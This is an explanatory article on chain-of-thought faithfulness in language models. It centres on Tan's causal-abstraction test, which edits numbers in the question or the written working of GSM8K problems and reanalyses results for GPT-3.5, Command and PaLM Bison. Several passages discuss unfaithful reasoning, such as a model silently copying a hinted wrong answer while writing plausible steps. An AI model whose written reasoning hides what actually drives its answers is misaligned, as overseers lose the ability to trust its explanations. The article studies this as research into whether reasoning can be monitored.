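# Causal abstraction tests of whether language models use the numbers in their chain of thought

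## Chain of thought, faithfulness and causal abstraction

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a language model writes before its final answer, such as the working for a school arithmetic problem. Even fluent working may not reflect how the model got its answer. In *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems* (2023), Juanhe (TJ) Tan of Stanford University presents one way to test this for arithmetic. Tan treated the written working as a small set of equations and checked whether the model's answers changed as those equations predict.

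Interest in chains of thought grew quickly after Wei, Wang and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022) put a few worked solutions before each new question. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model gave 27 when it answered directly, but after seeing worked solutions it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, such prompts more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models.

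### Why better accuracy does not settle the matter

Tan argues that a higher score with chain of thought does not prove that the model works out an intermediate number, writes it down, and then uses it to get the answer. As Tan recounts, Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that performance can also improve when models give an explanation after the answer. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have caused it, so something else must have raised the score, and the same thing could be at work when the reasoning comes first. Tan suggests that the prompt may push the model towards patterns from training texts that contain worked solutions, and that those texts may be more accurate than the rest.

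Wei and colleagues found evidence on the other side. They tested two Google models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, on GSM8K. When the reasoning came after the answer, the models did about as well as they did with no reasoning. Printing a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation the problem called for, didn't help either, which counts against the idea that a chain of thought helps only by giving the model extra computation. So for these two models it mattered that the reasoning came first and that it had content. This weakens Tan's worry for them but doesn't remove it, because an average benchmark score can't show that the written 3 produced the 9. Models with different training may also behave differently.

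Reading the chains doesn't show whether the model uses them either. Wei and colleagues examined 50 problems that LaMDA had answered correctly and found correct reasoning in 48 of them. This pattern would appear whether the model works from its chain or an accurate hidden calculation produces both the chain and the answer.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, name the candidate structures. In a causal chain, the question leads to the written steps and the steps lead to the answer. If someone changes the 3 in the apple problem to a 5, the model should finish with 11. In a common cause, a process inside the network produces both the steps and the answer from the question, with no causal link between them. Changing the 3 to any other number would leave the answer at 9. In a full connection, both routes operate, and the answer after the edit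 depends on which has more influence.

The design of a language model permits all of these structures, since each new word can depend on the question as well as on the chain. Which structure holds depends on the model and the task. Bao and colleagues found different structures in the same model, GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, replacing the numbers in its chains with random digits cut accuracy from 74% to 2%, while a misleading hint in the instructions made no difference, so the structure looks like a causal chain. On the addition of six- and nine-digit numbers, similar damage to the chains lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but the misleading hint lowered it from 78% to 23%, so the model seems not to have used the chain.

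A fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the model used the damaged step, though. If damaging the chain changes the answer from 9 to 11, the model may have followed the damaged step correctly, whereas a change from 9 to 40 may mean the damage just disrupted its reasoning. Both answers count as wrong, so an experimenter has to specify the expected new answer in advance to tell the two cases apart.

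### Faithfulness and causal reliance

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who reads a system's explanation of why a defendant is likely to reoffend. If the explanation is persuasive but misdescribes how the system reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

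Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't grade faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need one. They want faithfulness graded by degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will misdescribe the model on some inputs, and no explanation would meet a yes-or-no standard.

Causal reliance is a narrower property, which holds when changing the written reasoning changes the answer in the way the reasoning implies. In the apple problem, it means that replacing the 3 with a 5 changes the answer to 11. If no edit to the steps would change the answer, the written reasoning only accompanies the answer and does not help produce it. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) makes this point about using chains as a safety tool. Relying on a chain is also different from needing it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026)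 separates whether a model needs its chain, which experimenters test by removing steps, from whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next. A model might be able to solve the apple problem without any written steps and still follow a wrong number when one is written.

It is easy to construct a case in which a model relies on its chain of thought but the chain is unfaithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, imagine a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides 5 and 12. The correct answer is 30, but the prompt contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model writes several sound steps, copies the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, and answers 32. Barez and colleagues treat this as a failure of dependence, because the written steps are not the real reason for the answer. But if an experimenter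 changed the 32 in the last step to 31, the model might well answer 31. It would then pass a test of causal reliance, even though its chain doesn't show that the 32 came from the hint.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make the same separation in terms of information. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer, and ask for three things:

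- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the chain.

Necessity is the closest of these to causal reliance, but Jia and colleagues point out that a transcript alone cannot establish it. Testing for it requires changing the chain and checking whether the answer changes. They also note that a necessary chain can still omit important information from the prompt, as the triangle's chain does.

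A chain of thought can arguably also be faithful without the model causally relying on it. A hidden process could subtract 20 from 23, add 6, and write a correct report of both steps without ever using the report. Editing the report would not change the answer, so there would be no causal reliance. But the report would accurately describe how the model got to 9, and it is hard to see why it would be unfaithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. Jia and colleagues would not count it as faithful, because they require necessity. Neither would Barez and colleagues, who list four requirements: the steps must be relevant to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the chain must disclose the important causes, and the reasoning should be sound. They hedge on soundness, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. A test of causal reliance therefore covers part of what people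 want from faithfulness, and how much it covers depends on the definition.

### Causal models and interventions

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. The term "causal abstraction" comes from a theory about when a simple description of a complicated system is true. The theory starts from causal models.

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for computing some of them from others. The apple problem can be written as a causal model with five variables. The question sets *start* to 23, *used* to 20 and *bought* to 6. The rules for the other two are *left* = *start* − *used* and *total* = *left* + *bought*.

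An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other independent variables as they were. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as replacing the variable's rule with a constant. Setting *left* to 5 makes *total* 11, while *start* stays at 23 and *used* at 20, even though 23 − 20 is not 5. Because of this inconsistency, a process that uses *left* would answer 11, while a hidden process working straight from the question would still answer 9. Changing the question to 25 apples would also make *left* 5 and *total* 11, but both processes would then answer 11, and the experiment could not tell them apart.

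Causal abstraction is the relation in which a simple causal model correctly predicts how a complex system responds to matching interventions. Researchers need something like it to understand neural networks. A researcher with access to a network can inspect every number and operation, but Geiger and colleagues observe that this complete low-level account still leaves people with no understanding of what the network is doing. They compare this to the weather, where scientists make progress by grouping vast numbers of small variables into a few large ones. Causal abstraction theory defines when such a grouping represents the causes correctly.

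### Swapping a state between two inputs

The Stanford AI Lab explains the standard test with a small network that adds three numbers without error. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, and then adds the third. The network has three hidden units, L1, L2 and L3, and the researcher suspects that L3 holds S1.

In the causal model, S1 is 4 and the output is 9 on the input [1, 3, 5], while S1 is 9 and the output is 15 on [4, 5, 6]. If we run the causal model on [1, 3, 5] again but set S1 to 9, its value on the second input, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

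We then intervene on the network in the same way. We run it on [4, 5, 6] and record the state of L3. Then we run it on [1, 3, 5] and, partway through, overwrite L3 with the recorded state. This is an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal state of a network with the state it takes on a different input. If the network outputs 14, that is evidence that L3 plays the role of S1, because the output would generally be different if L3 held something else.

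| What L3 holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Sum of all three | 15 |
| First number only | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

Ordinary testing could not distinguish these cases, because in every one of them the network adds correctly. The two rows that give 12 show why a single swap isn't enough either. The full condition covers every pair of inputs. Write *C* for the causal model, *N* for the network, *c* for a variable in the causal model and *n* for the part of the network that supposedly matches it. For any two inputs *i* and *i′*,

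$$C_{c \leftarrow i'}(i) = N_{n \leftarrow i'}(i)$$

The left side is the causal model's output on *i* when *c* takes the value it would have on *i′*. The right side is the network's output on *i* when *n* takes the state it would have on *i′*. If the two sides agree for all pairs, *n* plays the causal role of *c*. If every variable in the causal model has such a counterpart in the network, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network.

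Real networks rarely agree with the causal model on every intervention, so researchers report the proportion on which the two outputs are equal, called interchange intervention accuracy. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) warn in *MIB* that this score depends on the choice of input pairs, because a careless sample can miss the cases that would distinguish one hypothesis from another.

Their benchmark also suggests how hard the method is to apply in practice. One task tests the hypothesis that a model does two-digit addition by carrying the one, as children learn to do. If the carry from 17 + 25 is replaced with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the predicted output drops from 42 to 32. Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gets 96% of such additions right, but the best search that Mueller and colleagues ran for its carry variable reached only 65% agreement with the predictions,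 even at the most favourable layer of the network. The search may have missed where the model keeps the carry, or the model may not add by carrying at all.

The first difficulty with working inside a network is finding where it stores a variable. The variable could be stored in a single unit, a group of units or a combination spread across many units, and the Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possible matchings astronomically large. The second difficulty is knowing which internal change corresponds to which value. Even if L3 holds S1, its state is just a number or a list of numbers, with no label to show which state means 9. The interchange intervention avoids this second problem by copying the state from a run in which S1 is known to be 9.

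Neither difficulty arises for a written chain of thought, because the 3 is visible in the text and replacing it with a 5 changes the value it represents to 5. Tan therefore uses the theory of causal abstraction but edits the text directly instead of performing interchange interventions.

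## How the test edits a number and scores the answer

Tan took the questions from the test set of GSM8K, the part that developers keep out of training so they can measure models on it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K because even the largest language models of the time did badly on word problems that take several simple steps. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, later put the accuracy of the best models at about 95% and noted that some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K scores for new models. Easy questions are useful for Tan's test because an experimenter can only study how a model reaches its answers on questions the model can answer.

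GSM8K also contains some broken questions. Vendrow and colleagues checked 300, threw out 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. In one broken question, a farmer has ten stalls of cows, then buys 40 more cows and divides them among "the twenty stalls". A question like this would be a problem for Tan's test, because two careful readers could write different causal models for it. A wrong answer in the key would matter less, because Tan compares the model's answers with the causal model's predictions.

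Tan tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command and Google's PaLM Bison, all now several generations old. Tan adapted the prompt from "Let's think step by step". Kojima and Gu (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that this phrase could draw out a chain of thought with no worked solutions in the prompt. Tan also set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, to 0. At 0 the model should always pick the word it scores highest, so the same text should always get the same continuation. If the answer changes after an edit, the edit should be the reason.

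### From a chain to a causal model

Tan collected chains for 100 questions, rated each chain from 0 to 4, and used only the 27 questions on which all three models had written a chain rated 4. The test needs chains with clear steps because a chain that jumps straight from the question to the answer has no intermediate number to edit, and muddled working makes it hard to say what the answer should be after an edit. Using the same questions for every model also makes the models easier to compare, though it leaves out questions that any of them handled poorly.

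One of the questions is about a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and another 67 fruit scattered over the bush. The chain works out that 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187. As a causal model, this is

$$\textit{clustered} = \textit{clusters} \times \textit{size}, \qquad \textit{total} = \textit{clustered} + \textit{scattered}$$

The question gives *clusters*, *size* and *scattered*, so these are the input nodes. The chain computes *clustered* and uses it in the next step, which makes it an intermediate node. The value of *total* is the answer rather than an intermediate node, because no later step uses it. Changing it would only show whether the model copies its last line.

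Tan drew up the causal models by hand, which limits how many questions the test can cover. Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *KisMATH*, later automated a similar job and produced graphs for 983 GSM8K problems. Their program extracts every mathematical expression from the question, the working and the answer. It links the answer to earlier expressions that match it or share a term with it, then does the same for each of those until it reaches the question. About a tenth of the problems in their whole dataset needed repairs by hand, mostly because the program couldn't read their formatting.

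The automatic graphs are less precise than Tan's because the matching rule could link two unrelated 20s, such as 20 fruit and 20 minutes. A person writing the equations would link them only if one step takes its number from the other. Tan's test needs this precision because each causal model has to predict an exact number.

### Why there are no interchange interventions

Tan edits the text, which according to the paper makes interchange interventions unnecessary. These interventions swap internal states between two runs of a network, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes them as a key method for assessing causal abstraction. Readers often assume from the title of Tan's paper that Tan used them, because they are closely associated with the theory.

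In the raspberry chain, *clustered* is just the text "120" in one sentence. Copying "206" from the chain for another question would give the same text as typing it, so Tan doesn't need a second question to supply the new value. Typing also lets an experimenter use values that the original story could hardly produce, such as 206, which can't be divided into whole clusters of 20 fruits.

This convenience limits the test, which can show that the written 120 plays the role of *clustered* in producing the answer, but not where the network represents the number after reading it or how it does the addition. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe Tan's idea accurately in *From Observation to Intervention* when they say that rationales can be interpreted as implicit causal models.

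### Editing the chain

To test whether a model uses the 120, Tan changes it to 206 in the chain, so the sentence reads 6 × 20 = 206, and leaves the question unchanged. Tan cuts the chain at the end of that sentence, and the language model continues from there. Without the cut, the model could copy the old answer from the next step in the original chain, 120 + 67 = 187.

The causal model predicts 206 + 67 = 273. There are three kinds of result:

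- **273** means the answer followed the edit. This is the only result that counts as a success.
- **187** means the model restored the original result. It may have noticed the false sum and corrected it, or it may have worked from the question without using the edited number.
- **Any other number** is some other failure. A model that answers 263, for instance, may have used the 206 and slipped in the addition.

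The last case shows that the scoring is strict. An answer of 263 suggests that the edited number affected the model, but it counts the same as an answer unrelated to 206. Tan's measure can therefore understate how often the chain influences the answer. But a model is unlikely to succeed by luck, because if the edit only disrupted its reasoning, it would seldom answer exactly 273.

### Editing the question

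Tan edits input nodes in the question instead. To change *clusters* from 6 to 9, Tan changes the number there and has the model write a new chain from the start. For a bush with 9 clusters, the causal model predicts 9 × 20 + 67 = 247.

An answer of 247 counts as a success, but as in the apples example, a model that works everything out internally would also answer 247. Such a model could score 100% on the input nodes without relying on any number it had written.

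| How the model gets its answer | Change 6 to 9 in the question | Change 120 to 206 in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the written intermediate number | 247 | 273 |
| Works from the question and ignores the chain | 247 | 187 |

Only the edit to the chain distinguishes the two. Geiger and colleagues make the general point that two models can behave identically, meaning they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and still have different internal structures. A method based only on behaviour will give the same explanation for both.

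Input edits are still useful. If a language model gets 187 on the original question but can't get 247 when there are 9 clusters, the equations don't describe how its answers vary even across ordinary versions of the problem. It may have memorised the original, or it may be unreliable at this kind of question. Success on the input nodes is also some evidence that the causal model captures the question correctly. But it shouldn't count towards an estimate of how much the language model relies on its chain, so a single score that mixes the two kinds of node is hard to interpret.

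Ye and colleagues' method for picking out good worked solutions to use as prompt examples has a similar problem. They have a language model turn a chain into a short program, replace the program's numbers with those from a similar question, and check whether the program gets that question right. They treat a chain that passes as faithful. A pass is good evidence that the chain contains a method that works on more than one question. But the program computes the new answer, so a pass can't show that the language model used the chain to reach the original one, since the model could have written down a sound method and ignored it.

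### How many edits, and how Tan scores them

Tan limited the values that an edit could use and made up to 10 edits to each node. Word problems need a limit on values because an edit could otherwise create an impossible quantity, such as a bush with −4 clusters. A model that rejected the number as impossible would fail the test for a reason unrelated to whether it uses its chain of thought.

This came to between 1,323 and 1,403 interventions per model, or about 50 per question. With at most 10 edits per node, the questions must have averaged at least about five nodes each. Many of these interventions change the same number in the same chain, so their results are not independent. If a model ignores an edit that changes the 120 to 206, it will probably also ignore one that changes it to 95.

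The success rate is the percentage of interventions after which the language model's answer equals the causal model's prediction, averaged first over the nodes of each question and then over the questions. Write *Q* for the set of questions, *V<sub>q</sub>* for the nodes of question *q*, and *E<sub>v</sub>* for the values that Tan tried at node *v*. Then

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{100}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{1}{|V_q|}\sum_{v \in V_q}\frac{1}{|E_v|}\sum_{e \in E_v}\mathbf{1}\left[M_{v \leftarrow e}(q) = C_{v \leftarrow e}(q)\right]$$

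Here *M* is the language model's answer after the edit and *C* is the causal model's prediction. The bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Including only the intermediate nodes in *V<sub>q</sub>* gives the success rate for edits to the chain.

The averaging stops long problems from dominating the result. Suppose one question has a single intermediate node, where 9 of 10 edits succeed, and another has four, where 4 of 10 succeed at each. Pooling all 50 edits gives 25 successes, or 50%. Tan's averaging by question gives 90% and 40%, and so 65% overall. The pooled figure is also valid, but it describes a typical edit rather than a typical problem.

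The answers also contain some noise, because hosted models aren't fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature 0, with a few solved examples in each prompt. It gave the same answer all ten times on 62.8% to 96.4% of the questions, depending on the task. When they ran a small open model on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its output was the same every time. They suspect the variation comes from how companies run hosted models, but they couldn't check.

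Those tasks had no chains of thought and were not GSM8K problems, so the percentages may not carry over to Tan's test. Still, they make a single changed answer weaker evidence than it seems. The noise is more likely to hide reliance than to falsely suggest it, because it could easily change a 273 to another answer but would rarely change another answer to 273.

### Every edit to the chain leaves a false sum

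When Tan changes the 120 to 206, the chain contains the obviously false equation 6 × 20 = 206. Rewriting it as 10.3 × 20 = 206 would correct the arithmetic but contradict the 6 clusters given in the question. Any change to an intermediate number creates this kind of conflict.

Saha and colleagues point out that a language model can detect an error like this from the surrounding text and correct it. This makes an answer of 187 hard to interpret. A model that reads the false sum, checks it and restores the 120 is using its chain, as we would usually want, but a model that never uses the written number also answers 187. The success rate counts both as failures, so a low rate on intermediate nodes doesn't by itself show that the chain has no effect on the answer.

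Some edits are probably easier to catch than others. Most people would spot that 6 × 20 isn't 206, but few would notice at a glance that 347 × 28 isn't 9,816. If the same is true of models, the success rate will depend partly on how hard the arithmetic is to check.

The text that the model writes after the cut can help show whether it corrected the edited number or ignored it. If the model writes that the earlier figure was a mistake and that 6 × 20 is 120, it has openly corrected itself. If it just continues with 120 + 67 = 187, it may have corrected the error without saying so or ignored the edited number.

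## What the three models did with edited numbers

Tan first checked whether writing a chain of thought helped these 2023 models, and all three did much better on the 1,319 test questions when the prompt asked for one. Each model's chains for 100 questions were also rated, with a 4 meaning that the chain solved the problem without a mistake.

| Model | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Correct answers that had a chain rated 4 |
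|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.8% | 77.4% | 99% |
| Command | 6.1% | 31.7% | 83% |
| PaLM Bison | 17.3% | 65.9% | 97% |

The accuracy figures are approximate because a program looked for the number after the word "Answer:", which the models sometimes left out. GPT-3.5's score of 45.8% without a chain is probably too high, since the model often wrote out its working even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

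Tan takes the last column as evidence that the content of the chain matters. Most wrong answers followed chains based on a misunderstanding of the question. If any text before the answer helped equally, right and wrong answers would follow chains of similar quality. Even when the chain was wrong, the model almost always gave the number reached in it. But a hidden process that produced both the chain and the answer would also make them agree, so Tan doesn't treat the agreement as proof of causal reliance, which the edits were meant to provide.

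### Success rates after the edits

These are the average success rates over the 27 questions that Tan selected:

| Model | Edits to the question (input nodes) | Edits to the chain (intermediate nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 60.3% |
| Command | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| PaLM Bison | 81.1% | 80.3% |

Tan's main conclusion is that all three models largely used their chains on these questions. If the written numbers had no influence, the success rates for edits to the chain would be close to 0, but the lowest is 60.3%. This argument holds up well because matches are very unlikely to happen by chance.

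Tan also notes that Command's two rates are nearly equal, as are Bison's, and suggests that each pair may reflect how fully the model follows the causal model as a whole. Results on individual questions make this less convincing. On one question, Bison succeeded for 10% of the edits to the question and 100% of the edits to the chain. On another, Command succeeded for 92.5% of the question edits and 45% of the chain edits. Command's two rates differ by about 17 points on the average question, and which one is higher varies, so their near-equality overall is probably a coincidence.

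Of the three models, GPT-3.5 had the highest success rate when numbers in the question were changed and the lowest when numbers in the chain were changed. Tan suggests that it may use its chain less than the other two models do. In many of the failures, it seemed to continue with the original number instead of the edited one, and in others it explicitly corrected the edit. Tan doesn't report how many failures were of each kind.

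### Comparing the models question by question

GPT-3.5's rate of following edits to the chain averaged 60.3%, but it varied widely across the 27 questions. The rate was at least 80% on 12 questions, including two where the model followed every edit, and 30% or lower on 8, including two where it followed none.

With so much variation, a gap between two models' averages could easily come from the particular questions in the set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models through their differences on each question, since they answered the same ones. Write *d<sub>i</sub>* for the difference between two models' success rates on question *i*, *d̄* for the average difference and *n* for the number of questions. The standard error, which estimates how much the average difference would vary from one sample of questions to another, is then

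$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Tan published success rates for each question but no standard errors, so we calculated the figures below from those rates, using the paired formula in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026). They cover only edits to the chain of thought.

| Comparison | Average difference | Standard error | Questions where the first model was higher / lower / tied |
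|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 minus Command | −6.0 points | 8.4 | 13 / 13 / 1 |
| GPT-3.5 minus Bison | −20.0 points | 5.3 | 2 / 21 / 4 |
| Command minus Bison | −14.0 points | 6.6 | 7 / 14 / 6 |

As a rough guide, a difference of less than two standard errors could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 and Command are therefore indistinguishable, and each beat the other on 13 questions. Removing one question, on which GPT-3.5 scored 0% and Command 100%, shrinks the difference from 6.0 points to 2.4. Tan's remark that GPT-3.5 scored lower than "even" Command is true of the averages, but 27 questions are too few to show that GPT-3.5 relies on its chain less than Command does.

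The gap between GPT-3.5 and Bison is much better supported, at nearly four standard errors. The gap between Command and Bison is just over two standard errors, so it is suggestive at best.

### The weakest model largely chose the questions

The 27 questions are also an unusual set. Of the 100 questions sampled, GPT-3.5 wrote a chain rated 4 on 80, Bison on 73, and Command on only 30. Tan needed questions on which all three had succeeded, so the set could have at most 30. It leaves out 3 of the questions on which Command succeeded and 53 of those on which GPT-3.5 did.

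A question that Command could solve without a mistake was probably easy for GPT-3.5, and a model may rely less on its written working when it could solve the problem without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* later found that models follow corrupted steps more often on harder tasks. GPT-3.5's 60.3% may therefore understate how much it relied on its chain for hard problems, and the rate might have been higher on the 53 questions that Tan left out.

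The selection could also make Command look worse, because a model that solves about a third of GSM8K will get some questions right by luck and will often fail when the numbers change. Command had originally solved all 27 questions but solved only 66.5% of the altered versions. The drop tends to be smaller when a study doesn't select questions that the model has already solved. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-ran a benchmark of altered GSM8K questions, on which the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, about as weak as Command, went from 36.0% on the originals to 27.5% on the variants.

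### Following the chain and slipping on the arithmetic

Some failed edits may reflect weak arithmetic, like the answer of 263 in the raspberry example. When asked for the average of five test scores (65, 94, 81, 86 and 74), Command wrote the correct formula but added the scores up to 665 instead of 400 and reported an average of 133. Edited numbers also tend to be more awkward than those in the original questions, which usually work out neatly.

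Edits to the question help distinguish a model that is weak at arithmetic from one that doesn't use its chain of thought. These edits leave the problem consistent, so a model that fails on them has trouble with the problem or its new numbers. Command failed on about a third of the edits to the question and about the same share of the edits to the chain. A model that always used its chain but often made mistakes could produce both results. GPT-3.5 failed on only about 5% of the edits to the question, so weak arithmetic can't explain why it failed on 40% of the edits to the chain.

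A rough way to allow for arithmetic is to look only at questions on which a model handled at least 90% of the edits to the question. In this reference's own calculation, the success rates for edits to the chain on those questions are:

- **Bison:** 92.5%, over 16 questions
- **Command:** 83.1%, over 6 questions
- **GPT-3.5:** 67.8%, over 21 questions

These figures are only a rough guide, because the sets of questions differ and Command's is tiny. They suggest that Command and Bison failed largely because they had trouble with the problems themselves, while GPT-3.5 failed for some other reason. On one question, GPT-3.5 solved every altered version of the problem but followed only 10% of the edits to its chain of thought. This supports Tan's view that GPT-3.5 was different, even though its average is indistinguishable from Command's.

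Tan offers two possible causes. OpenAI may have trained GPT-3.5 in a way that encouraged it to ignore or correct wrong steps, or GPT-3.5 may have seen some of the test questions in training. Tan's data can't rule out the second cause. A memorised answer would be no use once the question had changed, but it would still be available when only the chain was edited. Memorisation would therefore produce the pattern GPT-3.5 showed, with a high rate for edits to the question (94.8%) and a lower one for edits to the chain.

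### Whether relying on the chain makes a model more accurate

Bison had higher success rates than Command and was also more accurate on the whole test set. Tan suggests that models may do better at arithmetic partly because they use their chains, but accepts that GPT-3.5 complicates this suggestion. GPT-3.5 was the most accurate model but had the lowest average success rate on edits to the chain. Its average over all nodes was the highest (83.0%) because of the edits to the question, which any good problem-solver would pass with or without a chain.

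Three models are too few to settle whether success rate is related to accuracy. If the two were unrelated, three models would still rank in the same order on both measures one time in six, and two models would do so half the time. The models also came from different companies and differed in many ways besides how much they used their chains. Greater skill at arithmetic would by itself raise both a model's accuracy and its success rate, without either causing the other.

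How much a chain improves accuracy is arguably a better measure than total accuracy, since a model that ignores its chain should gain little. Bison gained the most, at 48.6 points, against 31.6 for GPT-3.5 and 25.6 for Command. Bison also followed the most edits, so this measure fits Tan's suggestion a little better. But this compares only three models, and GPT-3.5's gain is understated to the extent that it wrote chains without being asked. A stronger test would change how much a single model relies on its chain, keep everything else the same, and measure its accuracy.

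### Seven sodas and four waters

Tan gives one full example of GPT-3.5 correcting itself. The problem is to find the cost of three sodas and two waters when seven bottles of soda cost \$21 and four bottles of water cost \$8. In the chain of thought, a soda comes to \$3 and a water to \$2. Tan changed the price of a water to \$49, so the last line before the cut read "\$8.00 ÷ 4 = \$49". After this edit, the causal model predicts 3 × 3 + 2 × 49 = 107.

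GPT-3.5 continued with "Oops", wrote that the previous calculation seemed to contain a mistake, and redid the division to get \$2. It then answered \$13, which is correct for the original question but counts as a failed edit.

Tan argues that GPT-3.5 could object to the 49 only if it had read it and had its own internal representation of the correct price to compare it with. Tan takes that representation as a sign of an internal process that doesn't depend on the chain. The objection does show that GPT-3.5 read the 49, but the second part of the argument doesn't follow.

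The numbers needed for the correct price are still in the text. The chain contains "\$8.00 ÷ 4" immediately before the wrong result, and the question also gives the 8 and the 4. GPT-3.5 could have read them from either place and divided again, and the example doesn't show which. If it used the chain, the correction depended on the chain, but if it used the question, Tan is closer to being right.

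GPT-3.5 may not have needed the correct price to detect the mistake, since dividing \$8 by 4 can't give more than \$8, and 49 is too big. It flagged the mistake first, then wrote out a new division that gave \$2, and used that written \$2 in its final sum.

Later work on other models makes recalculation from the text plausible. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read numbers from the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. When the model was given three-digit additions, probes could read the first digit of the correct sum from its state at the equals sign with over 90% accuracy, even when the model then wrote a wrong sum. The two numbers being added were readable in an early layer, but the sum became readable only in later layers, which suggests that the model calculated it while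 reading the equation. Sun and colleagues found similar results in chains for GSM8K problems that need only addition. An internal record of the right answer can therefore come from numbers in the chain.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested more directly whether models already have the answer before they write the chain. The models had to find A in puzzles such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3. Before the chain began, probes on Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, identified A only 18% of the time and B about half the time. During the chain, accuracy rose to at least 97% for both. Kudo and colleagues then used interchange interventions, which swap internal states between pairs of puzzles. Swapping the states at "B = 2 + 3" in the question hardly affected the value the model wrote for B, but swapping them where the chain repeated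 that equation did affect it.

In these puzzles, the model calculated from the line it had just written. The puzzles use single digits and a fixed format, and in some other models the question still had a weak influence. The result shows that a model can produce correct intermediate values without having them ready beforehand, but it doesn't show what GPT-3.5 did.

Spotting an error and calculating the right value may also be separate processes. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found that four small models detect arithmetic errors largely by checking whether numbers in the text match. For example, if a solution says 5 + 8 = 16 and then gives 13 apples, the models can detect the mismatch between 16 and 13. This check happens in layers before the network has fully worked out the result. GPT-3.5 can't have used quite this check on the price of water, which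 appears only once. Still, the finding weakens the assumption that a model must have the right answer before it can notice a wrong one.

### Obvious errors and the apparent author of the chain

How often a model corrects an edit also depends on the edit's size. Tan usually drew new values from between 0 and 100, or up to twice the original if that was higher. For a \$2 bottle of water, most of these values are absurd. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) compared small and large errors in chains from GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5. On GSM8K problems, GPT-4 still reached the right answer 79% of the time when they added 1 to a number in its chain, and 98% when they added 101. Smaller edits might therefore have given GPT-3.5 a higher success rate in Tan's test.

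Yee and colleagues also varied where they placed the error. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95% of errors in numbers that had already appeared correctly and 79% of errors in newly calculated results. Recovery fell to 26% when the chain repeated the wrong result. Repeating the error should have made little difference if GPT-4 had been producing its answers independently of the chain.

Models may also treat an error differently depending on who seems to have made it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 open models the same mistakes either in the user's message or as the start of the model's own reply. On average, the models reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the mistake seemed to be their own. Tan sent GPT-3.5 the question followed by the edited chain. If GPT-3.5 treated the chain as the user's writing, it may have corrected more edits than it would have in its own working.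 Command's prompt also differed, because Tan had to add "Continue from here" to make it finish the chain.

### Limitations that Tan states

Tan warns against generalising from three models and a small set of questions, all from one dataset, and recommends repeating the test on a larger scale. Other kinds of reasoning or a higher temperature might give different results. The test covered only correct chains, so it doesn't show whether models follow the causal models that their incorrect chains suggest. Better checks on the chain ratings would help too, such as measuring how well different raters agree.

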